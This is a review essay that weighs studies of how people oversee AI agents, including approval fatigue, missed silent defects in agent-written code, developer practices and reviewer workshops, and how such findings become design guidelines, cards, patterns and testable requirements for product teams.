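The rise in confidence among people who had missed an error is the only result in the table whose interval excludes zero, and only barely. The calculation also treats the two sets of answers as independent, although the same 12 people supplied both. Still, the rise has a plausible cause. The interface put a green check mark next to each requirement that the agent's trace recorded as complete, even when the trace was wrong, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the check marks reassured people.

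The researchers also wrote the summaries by hand. In a product, a model would have to write them, and it would add its own mistakes. The agent in the third study ran on GPT-5, now an old model, and a newer one would probably make fewer errors of the kind participants were looking for. A team could reasonably build a prototype that lists an agent's assumptions, since participants liked the list and some used it to find errors. Before shipping the list as a safety feature, the team should count how many errors people miss with and without it.

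### Checks that could not have found the error

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence of where checking goes wrong. Its 36 participants, most of whom rated themselves intermediate Python programmers, each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the supplied tests fail in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning it was wrong but passed the tests. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

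Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. People in the Magentic-UI study were also often confident when they had missed errors. This agreement makes the finding somewhat more credible because the two teams used different participants, tasks and agents.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond running the supplied tests, but often their checks could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code for totalling a club member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal this error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

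| What the participant did | Cases, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk connected with the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test. The largest drop, from 65 to 40, occurs where people have to decide what to check, so helping them decide might achieve more than reminding them to be careful. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that future systems point out untested requirements, but they did not try this.

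The 39% average depends too much on the study's tasks, participants and low stakes to be quoted for users in general. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a different choice of defects would have produced a different average. It also varied with skill, from 17% among the six beginners to 57% among the seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. One participant said they would have checked more if the task had been serious.

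Because the researchers chose the defects themselves, the result doesn't depend on how often a particular model errs. But four of every six pieces of code were wrong, which is far from normal use. That could matter because participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If a single success is enough to make people relax, users of an agent that is nearly always right will check even less than these participants did. The 11 cases came from only six people, however, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

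Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the difference is the time it takes to make the repair. Even so, a team that judges a review screen by how quickly people finish could end up rewarding the sessions in which they miss the most.

### What developers say they do at work

People also rely on passing tests outside the laboratory. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise software agents. Several treated a passing test suite as a sign that the agent's code was correct. One argued that with good enough tests, nobody would need to look at the code. But somebody still has to think of the test that matters, as the refund example shows.

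The developers described four forms of oversight work. Before giving the agent a task, they set limits and wrote standing instructions, such as a list of things it must never delete. The researchers call this a priori control. In co-planning, developers drafted a plan with the agent or split a large job into small pieces they could test separately. Real-time monitoring meant watching the agent work and stopping it if necessary, which they rarely did. Post hoc review, which they discussed most, meant checking the result afterwards.

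The developers took shortcuts to keep up with the volume of code to review. Besides trusting tests, they skimmed the agent's summaries, assumed it had followed its plan, and deferred to it on unfamiliar subjects. One shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. The assumption about plans resembles what happened in the Magentic-UI studies, where people accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable. Not everyone worked this way, and one developer said of the agent's code, "I read every single line."

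Interviews like these are good evidence that a practice exists, but they can't establish how common it is or whether it catches errors. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and all 17 were experienced with agents at a time when many people were new to them. The interviewers asked what developers did before, during and after the agent's work, so the division into four forms partly reflects the questions, as Dhanorkar and colleagues acknowledge.

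The finding about real-time monitoring is the most likely to go out of date. These developers gave their agents small jobs that finished quickly, so there was little to watch. An agent that works for hours may need someone to check on it while it runs, so removing the live view on the basis of these interviews would be a mistake.

The interviews support giving people more ways to supervise an agent, such as editing a plan or setting limits in advance, but not replacing prompts with them. Yan's result on standing rules showed that a popular practice can be less protective than the alternative.

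### Studies of how the work feels

People also have to be willing to keep doing the work of oversight. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), 12 people with experience of grading in psychology or computer science took part in four design workshops. They received 82 student answers on paper, graded by an AI, and had 20 minutes to check the grades, or about 15 seconds per answer.

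Most of them started grading everything again. They found this slow and frustrating, and one said they had "reverted to old habits of grading exams". When they later designed their own interfaces, they grouped the answers so a person could concentrate on the important ones, such as those from students just below the pass mark. Some left out the button for accepting each grade because it encouraged people to judge every answer.

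The researchers used the workshops and a theory of job design to draw up 12 considerations for designers of oversight interfaces. These include how the interface makes the overseer's role clear and how it gives feedback on what an intervention achieved. The researchers present them as points for reflection rather than rules, which is appropriate because nobody measured whether the participants' designs helped anyone find a wrong grade.

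A year later, several of the same researchers spent three months studying eight tutors on a university statistics course, whose oversight job was to review conversations between students and an AI learning assistant (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*). Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments had any effect.

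In week nine the researchers introduced six changes, which the tutors used for about three weeks. The tutors most valued a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other. They also noticed when the researchers used their comments to revise the assistant's instructions, but this happened only once, and the tutors remained unsure whether their work mattered.

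This study is more realistic than the others because the tutors were doing their actual jobs for a whole term, but it does worse on most of the other questions. It had eight participants, who received all six changes together, so we can't tell which change had which effect. The researchers based the changes on their own earlier framework and then sorted the tutors' comments under its headings, so the study is a poor independent test of that framework. The tutors' questionnaire answers also sometimes differed from what they said in discussions. They spoke warmly of the sharing page, but seven of the eight rated the work as no more sociable than before, or less so. Again, nobody measured how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught.

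In this case it would have been hard to measure, because the tutors didn't agree on what counted as a mistake. One noticed that they had criticised the assistant for something in one conversation and for the opposite in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can display a standard or help people discuss it, but someone in charge has to decide what the standard is. Similarly, with approval prompts, a team can't test whether users stop an agent from overstepping until the team has decided what counts as overstepping.

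The tutor study therefore supports some advice that is easy to follow, such as giving reviewers a written standard and telling them what happened to their comments. Neither study tested whether overseers who enjoy their work catch more errors, though that may well be true.

### Whether people can do the job at all

All this advice assumes that people can oversee an AI system well under the right conditions. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, disputes this. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight of algorithms in government. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Green defines human oversight as a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision, which would also cover an approval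 prompt.

He argues that most of the research suggests people cannot reliably perform the oversight that these policies assign to them. He also argues that the policies do harm, because the presence of a person makes a faulty system look acceptable. An agency can then adopt an algorithm it should have rejected, and when the algorithm causes harm, the blame falls on the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

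Green wrote about tools such as risk scores for judges, before AI agents were widely used, but he notes that much of his analysis applies outside government. The second part of the argument applies easily to AI agents. A company can point to its approval prompt as evidence that a human was in control, and to the user's click as evidence of who was responsible. If the user had no realistic chance of spotting the problem, the prompt has protected the company more than the user.

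One reply to Green is that people fail at oversight because of how the task is set up, and that better interfaces and narrower tasks can help. The workshop paper by Faas and colleagues draws on a theory that fits this reply, though it does not answer Green directly. According to the theory, overseers need the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the system and the situation, control over their own attention, and the intention to do the job properly. An overseer who lacks any one of these will fail, however hard they try. The tutors had very little power, since their comments changed the assistant only once. The programmers who missed silent defects did not know which requirements the tests left out.

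Narrowing the task can remove some of the difficulty of oversight. Deciding whether an agent may delete one named folder is easier than supervising everything it does in an afternoon. Dissanayake and colleagues also report that participants readily identified faulty code when a test failed, but the comparison overstates the advantage of visible failures because participants could not submit their work until the tests passed.

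The best experimental support for the reply comes from an older study, *To Trust or to Think*, in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, design features that interrupt quick decisions to make people think. They showed 199 crowd workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

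These three obstacles made people follow bad suggestions less often than showing an explanation straight away did, but they did not eliminate the problem. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a product team that chose among these designs by asking users which they preferred would probably have picked one of the least effective.

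Cognitive forcing has remained influential, but researchers have been slow to test it on agents. In 2025 de Jong and others published a version that uses partial explanations. A year later, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues still listed cognitive forcing as a possible future addition to the review of an agent's trace, and none of the five recent oversight studies tried it. The original experiment was a single session in which people chose food, so it is weak evidence about how people respond to the same obstacle every day. A 30-second wait before each of 20 approvals in an hour would take up ten minutes, and users might well spend that time looking at something else. The original experiment's sample of 199 was the largest among these studies, but it is small beside the 1,053 testers in an experiment by Anthropic.

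This evidence supports both Green's view that adding a person to a process guarantees nothing and his critics' view that design can make some difference. Green's own proposal is compatible with both. He would still allow human oversight, but an agency would have to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and get public approval before using it. A product team could adopt the evidence requirement, counting an approval prompt as a safeguard only after watching people use it and seeing how many bad actions they stop.

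### What each finding supports

The ratings in this table are judgments based on the five questions. "Moderate" means a team could act on the finding while checking the result with its own users, and "weak" means the finding is a reason to run a test.

| Finding | Strength of evidence | Advice it supports | Advice it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pay less attention to prompts they see often | Fairly strong for phone and computer warnings; for agents, mainly developers' own reports | Ask less often, and save prompts for actions that matter | A fixed number of prompts that is safe for everyone |
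| People are often confident about errors they have missed | Moderate: Dissanayake and colleagues with 36 people, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues with 12 | Measure oversight by planting errors and counting how many people catch | Using confidence or satisfaction as evidence of safety |
| People accept faulty code because it passes the tests | Moderate: an experiment with 71 silent defects, and interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues | Tell users what the tests did not cover, and check whether this helps | Treating a passed test as a completed review |
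| A list of requirements and assumptions speeds up review | Weak: 12 people, and the interval includes zero | Build a prototype and count missed errors | Shipping it as a safety feature, or concluding that it can never improve accuracy |
| A visible failure makes people more careful, but only briefly | Weak: six people in the key comparison | A larger experiment | Staging false failures to keep users alert |
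| Developers supervise agents mostly before and after the work | Moderate that they do so, weak on how many: 17 interviews, 12 at one company | Offer limits and editable plans alongside prompts | Removing live monitoring, or replacing prompts with written rules |
| Overseers redo the AI's work, or lose interest when they see no effect | Weak: 12 people in workshops and eight tutors, with overlapping research teams | Give reviewers a clear role, a written standard and news of what changed | Claiming that more enjoyable oversight catches more errors |
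| Making people think before they accept a suggestion reduces overreliance | Moderate for one-off choices: Buçinca and colleagues with 199 people; untested in the recent agent studies | Try it on rare decisions with serious consequences | A delay before every approval |

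## Turning a finding into guidance designers can use

A finding firm enough to act on usually starts out in an academic paper, where few designers will see it. *Translational Resources* (Colusso, Bennett and colleagues, 2017), an earlier study by some of the researchers behind the three-stage model, asked 22 practitioners what they consult at work, and only two mentioned using peer-reviewed research. The researchers recruited through Meetup groups and designers' Slack channels and got mostly people who design online applications, so the result can't be generalized to the whole profession. The practitioners' reasons for not using research are more useful than the count, because any substitute for the paper would have to address them.

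### Why designers don't use papers

Several practitioners found academic writing boring or uncomfortable to read. The terms "behavior change" and "persuasion" put some of them off by reminding them of dark patterns (designs that trick users). Others couldn't find relevant papers because they didn't know what researchers call their problems. A designer who searches for "too many pop-ups" will probably not find a paper on polymorphic warnings. Papers can also cost money to access. Designers lose their library accounts when they leave university, and some ask friends in academia to download papers for them. Cost matters less for research on AI agents, much of which is free online.

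The hardest complaint to fix is that papers don't tell designers what to do. Practitioners wanted simple recommendations and thought researchers disliked making them. One designer of health software preferred research on the product's own users, because doctors already have "a hundred other notifications in their day". That objection is fair, since a study of students installing phone apps can't show how many prompts a doctor will read.

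Colusso and colleagues sorted the resources practitioners did use into four activities. For each activity, the last column of this table adds a form in which the finding about repeated prompts could reach a designer.

| Activity | What practitioners used | A usable form of the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the problem | Their own user research, books, articles, other designers' case studies | A diagram of a user's first month with an agent, marking when prompts appear and when reading stops |
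| Brainstorming | Image galleries such as Dribbble and Pinterest, idea cards | Screenshots of several ways to ask less often |
| Building | Interface libraries from Apple and Google, existing apps, programmers' forums | An approval component with code |
| Advocating a design to decision-makers | User research, reports from trusted organisations, occasionally academic research | One figure: refusals of dangerous apps fell from 87% to 64% in three weeks |

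Academic research appears only in the last row, and even there one designer wanted a bar graph instead of ten pages.

Many designers learn from finished products. When working on a media player, the health designer copied patterns from Google's, assuming Google had done a lot of research, and called this "a proxy for their research". If a leading agent handles approval well, copying could spread the design faster than any paper. But a weak design spreads just as easily, and the copier can't tell whether the original team tested its prompt on anyone.

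### What each form of guidance leaves out

HCI papers often end with design implications, which are short passages on what the findings mean for designers. Colusso and colleagues cite a list of six qualities of a good implication. The three scientific qualities are that it is valid, general and original. The three design qualities are that it opens up new possibilities, inspires designers to explore them, and is something they can act on. Researchers tend to write for the scientific qualities, and many of the implications they publish have never been tested.

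To find out what "actionable" meant, the researchers had a designer rewrite an implication from a study of computer games. The original proposed "skewing visualizations to present favorable comparisons". The designer's version began, "To motivate gamers to play more, upscale their performance". This is much clearer, and it adds a user and a plausible purpose that the original lacked, but the purpose may be wrong. Judging by its title, the study was about increasing gamers' performance, not getting them to play more. Anyone who read only the designer's version would take the added purpose for part of the finding.

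Cards go further than implications. A typical card describes a problem, a solution, where the solution has worked, and a brief reason, with pictures. Designers can spread cards on a table during a workshop, but a card has little room for evidence, and earlier studies found that designers had trouble understanding how to use them. Guidelines are shorter still and usually leave out the setting in which the advice was true. Design patterns are the easiest to use, especially when they come as files or code that a designer can paste into a product. They also lose their rationale most easily, because a pasted component works even if nobody remembers what it was for. Practitioners complained that designers post attractive screens in online galleries without explaining their choices or whether the design worked.

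### How Microsoft made its 18 guidelines

*A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (2020) compares guidelines for AI products from Microsoft, Google and Apple. Only Microsoft had explained how it developed and evaluated its guidelines, in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019). That paper is detailed enough to show where advice got lost.

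The team collected 168 candidate guidelines from industry, public articles and academic papers, and sorted them into 35 concepts. It then removed those it considered too vague ("build trust"), too specific ("establish that the bot is not human") or not particular to AI, which left 20. Eleven team members spent an hour looking for examples of these 20 in 13 AI products. The team merged or dropped guidelines that had few examples and rewrote the rest in a fixed format. Each had to be a rule of about three to ten words that started with a verb, followed by one sentence of explanation. The rule could not contain a conjunction, so that a designer could tell clearly whether a product followed it. For example, a guideline about invoking, correcting and dismissing the AI became three.

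Two of the original 20 guidelines were about oversight: telling the user when to take control, and falling back to a human where appropriate. The team found few examples of either and folded both into a guideline now called "Scope services when in doubt". Under it, a system that is unsure of the user's goals should clarify them or do less. The final wording doesn't mention handing over control, and it doesn't cover an agent that is sure what the user wants but is about to delete the wrong folder. The team also dropped advice to "be especially conservative in the beginning" because nobody could see it at work in a product.

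These decisions were reasonable for the products of the time, which mostly recommended, filtered or predicted things. But choosing guidelines by how often existing products follow them works poorly for safety advice, because some of the most useful advice may be about things no company has built yet.

The team next recruited 49 practitioners through mailing lists at a large software company. Each checked a feature of a familiar product, such as a voice assistant's reminders, against all the guidelines. Across 20 products they supplied 785 usable judgments: 313 that a product followed a guideline, 277 that it broke one, 89 in between, and 106 that the guideline didn't apply. "Make clear why the system did what it did" was among the guidelines that products broke most often, despite a large body of research on explaining AI. In 56 cases, people mistook one guideline for another, so the team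 reworded the confusing ones and had experts evaluate the changes.

The study is good evidence that practitioners can understand the guidelines and recognise them in real products, but it didn't test whether designers who have the guidelines make better products.

Li and colleagues used factorial surveys, in which people judge written scenarios that differ in planned ways, to study the effect on users. *Measuring User Experience Inclusivity in Human-AI Interaction via Five User Problem-Solving Styles* (2021) describes the 18 experiments, one for each guideline, which had 1,043 participants in total, or about 58 per experiment. Each participant read about two products, one that followed the guideline and one that broke it. The AI in the scenarios performed well for some participants and less well for others. In the 16 experiments that succeeded, people generally rated the product that followed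 the guideline as more useful and better to use. The AI's performance substantially changed this result for only one guideline, which was about learning from the user's behaviour.

But the participants read about the products instead of using them. A confirmation message that sounds considerate in a description can become irritating by the twentieth time someone sees it. Ratings are also a doubtful measure of oversight, as Buçinca and colleagues' food experiment showed. Microsoft calls the guidelines "evidence-based best practices" on its *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* web page, which now gives examples and design patterns for each one. The evidence supports that description if the aim is a product people understand and like, but it gives a team little reason to expect that users will catch more of an agent's mistakes.

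### Five years with one theory

Velt and colleagues recorded in unusual detail what happened to their theory at the media organisation. The theory, called trajectories, treats an experience spread over several places and devices as a journey. It distinguishes the journey the designer intended, the one the user takes, and the one people recount afterwards. It also identifies points where the experience is likely to break down, such as a change of device.

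The researchers began by explaining the theory through seminars, diagrams and a report. Months later they learned that the chief design director had created a job called "pathway producer", whose holder was commissioning projects called "pathways". The director had renamed the theory because "trajectories" sounded too academic. The company wanted to join up content from separate departments, so it used the part of the theory that helped with this and ignored most of the rest. One result was a project for music festivals, with a web portal and promotional wristbands.

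Two of the company's research staff later turned the theory into cards representing people, places, activities, devices, channels and pieces of content. Time is central to the theory, but no card represented it, so people had to show it by how they grouped the cards. A team then used the cards in two workshops on an online quiz meant to interest teenagers in technology jobs. The producers said the workshops had influenced important decisions, including a broader target audience. But they never carried out the strategy they had designed, mostly because it called for things outside their remit. Velt and colleagues concluded that it would be unrealistic to say the theory had directly shaped the finished quiz.

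One of the company's designers wrote the most complete version, an illustrated pamphlet for other designers, after attending a workshop at the university. It covered all the theory's concepts, renaming two, and connected them to methods designers already used. The researchers liked it enough to teach from it.

The researchers had the most control over the versions they wrote themselves. The versions they produced with the company fitted its work better but took constant effort to maintain. The pamphlet took them little effort, but they had no say in its contents, and another designer might have changed the theory beyond recognition without telling them.

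A theory of user journeys can still be useful after it is simplified, because its purpose is to give designers ideas. Simplifying a safety finding is riskier. If "show prompts only for actions the user cannot undo" becomes "show fewer prompts", a team can follow the advice by removing the prompts that protect users from irreversible mistakes. Researchers who hand over a finding like this should state which part must not change and ask to see the company's version before it circulates.

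### Translation by language models

Most researchers have neither the time nor the incentive to spend five years on one company, so some have tried to automate the work. *From Paper to Card* (Shin, Wang and Hsieh, 2024) describes a system that turns a design implication from a research paper into a two-sided card. The front has a title, a short description and a generated picture, and the back has a summary of the paper, a passage of evidence and a citation. The researchers first showed draft cards to 12 designers, who wanted the description to state who the users were, what kind of product the advice was for, and why designers should follow it. These three points are also a useful checklist for anyone who writes guidance by hand.

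*ReFinE*, from a team that includes the same three researchers, describes a plugin for Figma, a widely used design program. Working inside Figma suits the practitioners in the 2017 interviews, one of whom said that anything requiring them to leave their design tools was a "no go". The plugin reads a mockup and infers details such as its users, field and purpose. It then finds the eight most similar papers among 1,060 from the CHI 2024 conference, groups their design implications, and suggests specific changes, which it can often display on a copy of the mockup.

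| | Cards | Figma plugin |
|---|---|---|
| Who tried it | 21 designers | 12 designers |
| What they compared it with | The original passage from the paper | Searching a digital library for papers |
| Average rating for actionability (1 to 7) | 4.55, against 4.38 for the passage | 6.00, against 3.17 for searching |
| Average rating for validity (1 to 7) | 4.88, against 4.79 | 5.58, against 3.42 |
| Check against the source | Four of 12 paper authors found fault with the evidence on their card | Two annotators rated the relevance of suggestions to their sources at 3.82 out of 5 |
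| Quality of the resulting designs | Not measured | Not measured |

Designers found the cards more inspiring than the original text, and 15 of the 21 preferred them. But the difference in how actionable they found the two was small enough to be chance, so the cards made the research more pleasant to read without fixing the main complaint about it, that it was hard to act on.

The validity ratings are also less reassuring than they seem. One card advised designers to make chatbots polite, but the evidence on the back included the observation that some users might like a cheekier chatbot once they knew it. Four authors reported such problems, ranging from incomplete to misleading evidence. Designers, meanwhile, took the evidence and citation as signs of quality, and one said they "made it look professional". The check marks in the Magentic-UI study may have reassured people in the same way.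 The card system used GPT-3. A current model would choose better passages, but designers would still have no quick way to notice when it had chosen badly.

With the plugin, designers made an average of 5.5 changes to a mockup in 25 minutes, compared with 2.4 when they searched for papers themselves. They also started designing after about five minutes instead of 13 and found the work much less demanding. These are large differences for a study of 12 people. But hardly any designers normally search for papers, and comparing the plugin with a good set of guidelines, or with a general chatbot and no papers, would have been a harder test. Making more changes also doesn't necessarily improve a design.

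The plugin could cause trouble with safety advice in two ways. When the papers in a group disagree, the model follows the one closest to the designer's situation, so the designer may never learn of the disagreement. The plugin's suggestions also tended to add things to the screen, and its makers aren't sure whether this comes from the papers, their own system or a general tendency of language models. The best change for approval fatigue is often to remove prompts, but a tool that tends to add things might well suggest another warning. Some participants also wanted to hide the sources by default once they had decided the content was trustworthy, which would make both problems harder to notice.

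### Guidance for AI agents

Microsoft wrote its guidelines before products like today's agents existed. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) listed the decisions designers face with agents that click, type and scroll through ordinary software. They examined eleven agents announced in 2024 and 2025, then interviewed eight practitioners at a large technology company and revised the list. Finally, they gave 20 people tasks to do with a simulated agent, played by a researcher answering in a chat window.

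The result is a taxonomy of 21 topics in four groups: what the user asks for, how the agent explains its activity, how the user can control the agent, and what the user expects of it. Several topics concern oversight. They include showing the risk of high-impact actions, asking permission for them, and distinguishing levels of impact. They also include how users would discover errors and whether users can review a record of what the agent did.

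A designer can use this to check that a team hasn't forgotten something, but it contains few answers. It includes asking permission for risky actions, but doesn't specify which actions are risky or how often an agent can ask before people stop reading the requests. The 12 considerations for oversight interfaces by Faas and colleagues also leave such questions open. Given how weak much of the evidence is, this is better than inventing rules. Practitioners also disagree about the answers. In a later round of interviews, one said "everybody wants something different" when it comes to how independently an agent should work.

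The user test turned up no missing topics, but it was not very demanding. The researcher who sorted the participants' comments started from the existing topics, and the tasks covered only holiday rentals and online shopping. Other topics may come up with an agent that edits code or runs for a whole day.

Liang and colleagues later built AgentUXlab, a research tool in which designers assemble an agent's behaviour from blocks and run it in a browser. One block asks the user for confirmation, and a designer can attach it to a condition labelled "Risk", though the label still leaves open what counts as a risk. The block is closer to a pattern than the taxonomy is, because a designer can watch the confirmation appear during a task and judge whether it comes too often.

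### One finding written four ways

Take the difficulty of reviewing a long record of an agent's actions. The remedy tried in the Magentic-UI studies, a list of the agent's assumptions, looked promising but produced no measured rise in the errors people caught. As a design implication at the end of a paper, this might read:

> Interfaces for reviewing an agent's work could show the assumptions behind its answer as well as the steps it took.

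Only the word "could" now indicates how strong the evidence is. A reader can't tell how small the studies were, or that the benefit is unproven. The wording also no longer specifies the kind of task, since "an agent's work" covers far more than finished tasks with right and wrong answers.

In Microsoft's format, the same advice becomes a guideline:

> Show what the agent assumed. List the choices it made that the user did not specify.

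The guideline drops even the word "could", so an untested idea reads exactly like a well-supported one. A careful version would tell designers to show the assumptions and help users check them, but the rule against conjunctions would split this into two guidelines, and a team could adopt only the first. The first takes less work to build, but without the second it could give people false confidence.

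A design pattern has room to put some of this back:

> Use an assumption list when an agent finishes a task and gives an answer. Put each assumption on its own line above the answer, for example "Youth ticket price: not found, so estimated." Next to each assumption, put a link to the page where the agent looked and a button for correcting the value. Do not put a check mark beside anything the user has not checked.

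A designer could start building this the same day, but it applies to fewer situations. A coding agent that has changed 40 files may have made hundreds of small choices, and a list of them all would be another long record that nobody reads. The example also leaves out the hardest part, which is getting a model to write a list that includes the assumption that matters.

The simplest testable requirement would be "The results page lists the agent's assumptions." Anyone can check that in a minute, but a product would pass even if the list helped nobody. A more useful requirement is about what people do with it:

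> Forty intended users each review eight finished tasks, four with the list and four without. Two answers in each set of four are wrong. Users catch at least 75% of the wrong answers shown with the list, and reject no more correct answers than they do without it.

This gives 80 wrong answers per display. That is about the minimum needed to detect a rise from the original study's rate to 75%, so a cautious team would recruit more people.

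The requirement leaves out the reason for the list, so a team in a hurry could pass by planting errors that are easy to spot. No research supports the 75% figure, so someone has to choose it by considering how much harm a missed error could do. The right figure for aquarium tickets would be far too low for bank transfers. The test also covers only a single session, when the list is new. Users may read the list carefully that day and ignore it a month later, so the team would have to repeat the test with people who have used the product for several weeks.

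Some requirements come from law instead of research. For *RAI Guidelines* (2023), researchers at Nokia Bell Labs linked guidelines for AI developers to articles of the EU AI Act and to ISO standards. They asked 14 AI researchers, engineers, designers and managers how they could apply the guidelines and whether the links made sense. A legal link gives a company a reason to act that a paper on habituation cannot. It is evidence that the company has a duty, but the company still has to find out whether its way of meeting that duty works.

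A team could combine these versions by publishing the pattern with the requirement as its test, a link to the study, and a sentence on what remains unproven. That would take perhaps half a page, and a designer who wanted only the component could ignore most of it. The next person who wanted to remove the list, or copy it into a coding agent, could then find out what it was for and whether anyone had shown that it helped.

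## Getting guidance used inside a product team

A team can have accurate, specific guidance and still not use it, or read it only when the product is too far along to change. Companies have published more than a dozen sets of guidelines for AI products, but few researchers have studied how teams use them. *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2023) examines the use of Google's People + AI Guidebook.

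### What teams do with Google's guidebook

The guidebook has six chapters, on topics such as user needs, explanations and errors. It also contains design patterns, case studies, a glossary and a kit for running workshops. The patterns use three invented products as examples: a running app, a plant identification app and a learning app.

Yildirim and colleagues interviewed 31 designers, user researchers and product managers from 23 teams at 14 organisations (nine large companies, four startups and a non-profit). Sixteen of the 31 worked at Google. The interviewees' products ranged from medical diagnosis to code completion. The interviewers asked each person to go through a recent case in which they had used the guidebook and, where possible, to show the worksheets and other documents from it.

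The researchers expected to hear mainly about design. Participants used the guidebook to decide how a product should provide explanations, take feedback and handle errors, often by going through a user's journey and looking for points where something could go wrong. They also used it for work that had little to do with designing any particular screen.

One use of the guidebook was teaching. A participant gave a talk based on it to 60 to 80 designers and product managers, and a few others used its chapters to structure a course. People who had never worked on AI taught themselves from the guidebook before passing it on to their teams.

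Teams also used the guidance to agree on what terms meant. One designer said that colleagues sometimes used the same term for different things. Another, who worked on medical diagnosis, asked team members to separately fill in a worksheet on who the product was for and what it would do for them, and their answers differed. A team building an agent could easily have the same problem. An engineer may call an action reversible because a backup exists, while a designer calls it irreversible because no ordinary user would know how to restore the backup.

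A third use was winning arguments. One product manager said that without principles to refer to, a discussion about a feature comes down to personal preference. All four user researchers in the study cited the guidebook when they presented their own findings. One had faced data scientists who asked how far a set of interviews could generalise, and was glad to be able to cite Google's guidance as well. Citing the guidebook would help a poorly supported finding as much as a well-supported one, because colleagues who accept a recommendation on the strength of its appearing there have not looked at the evidence for it.

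Of the 23 teams, 11 had written their own guidance, using the guidebook as a benchmark. Most of it was playbooks, slide decks and collections of examples from the team's own field. One participant thought every company would have to write its own, however good the published guidance became, because each has to pick out what is relevant to it. But several said that colleagues often didn't know about the in-house version either.

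Companies are now doing the same for agents. *A Framework of User Experience Principles for Human-AI Agent Interaction* (Paimann, Valarini and Juhl, 2026) describes eight principles developed at the business software company SAP from a workshop, seven publications, a survey and 12 interviews. In the survey, 95% of participants wanted a person to confirm critical business decisions before an agent takes them. The interviewees' examples of critical decisions included spending above a set limit, choosing a supplier, and anything that affects employees. A team could build a confirmation prompt from that list, while most guidelines are not specific enough for this.

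The SAP principles rest largely on what people say they want, which is their weakness. One criterion is that a person always knows an agent's intended steps before it carries them out. A team that took this literally would show a message before every step, which is how approval fatigue starts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) identifies a similar weakness in the published frameworks of Salesforce and Amazon's cloud business, which discuss people's roles in overseeing agents but not how people tend to behave after overseeing them for a long time. A team that benchmarks itself against documents like these will probably leave this out too, so this is a good place for a researcher to contribute what is known about habituation.

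### What the guidebook interviews can't establish

Yildirim and colleagues recruited only people who had already used the guidebook, so their study doesn't cover teams that never opened it or that tried it and gave up. They acknowledge that their participants may be unusually keen on guidelines. The figure of 11 teams out of 23 therefore can't be applied to AI teams in general.

The researchers also had ties to what they were studying. Two of them had earlier helped develop industry guidelines, for which they cite the guidebook itself, although neither conducted interviews. Google funded the study, and its legal department reviewed and approved the manuscript. The researchers noticed no difference between participants inside and outside Google, but 31 interviews could easily miss a moderate one. No engineers or data scientists took part. A design manager reported that the engineering team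 found a workshop "incredibly useful", but the engineers themselves might have described it differently.

The largest uncertainty is whether the guidebook improved anyone's product. Participants often believed that it had, but six of them said they had trouble measuring the effect, and one wanted to know what other teams counted as "good enough" for launch. They mostly looked at adoption, satisfaction, engagement, how many tasks people completed and how long the tasks took. None of these measures would show whether users catch an agent's mistakes, so a team would still need a separate test with planted errors.

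### Why designers often arrive too late

Participants referred to the guidebook's chapter on data collection and evaluation less than any other. Most said they hadn't used its advice on data because they worked with models that someone had already trained. Of the 20 participants who were not in lead roles, only three had helped collect the original training data. One designer said that many projects arrived "pre-baked with machine learning", which left little opportunity to ask whether the product needed it.

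Sometimes the team had chosen the wrong problem. A product manager described data scientists who were trying to predict when all the relevant results of a search would have loaded. User research then showed that people cared only about the first three results. Most participants learned about serious problems during testing or after launch, when changes are expensive.

*Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* (Subramonyam, Im and colleagues, 2022) attributes much of this to separation of concerns, which means dividing software work so that each group can do its part without knowing the details of the others'. Its example is a to-do list app. A designer finds out how people manage their tasks and specifies the screens, and engineers build them. This works well until the app has to use an AI model to write the list from the user's emails. The list's contents then depend on the examples used to train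 the model. If the model treats every newsletter as a task, a designer who controls only the screen can do little about it.

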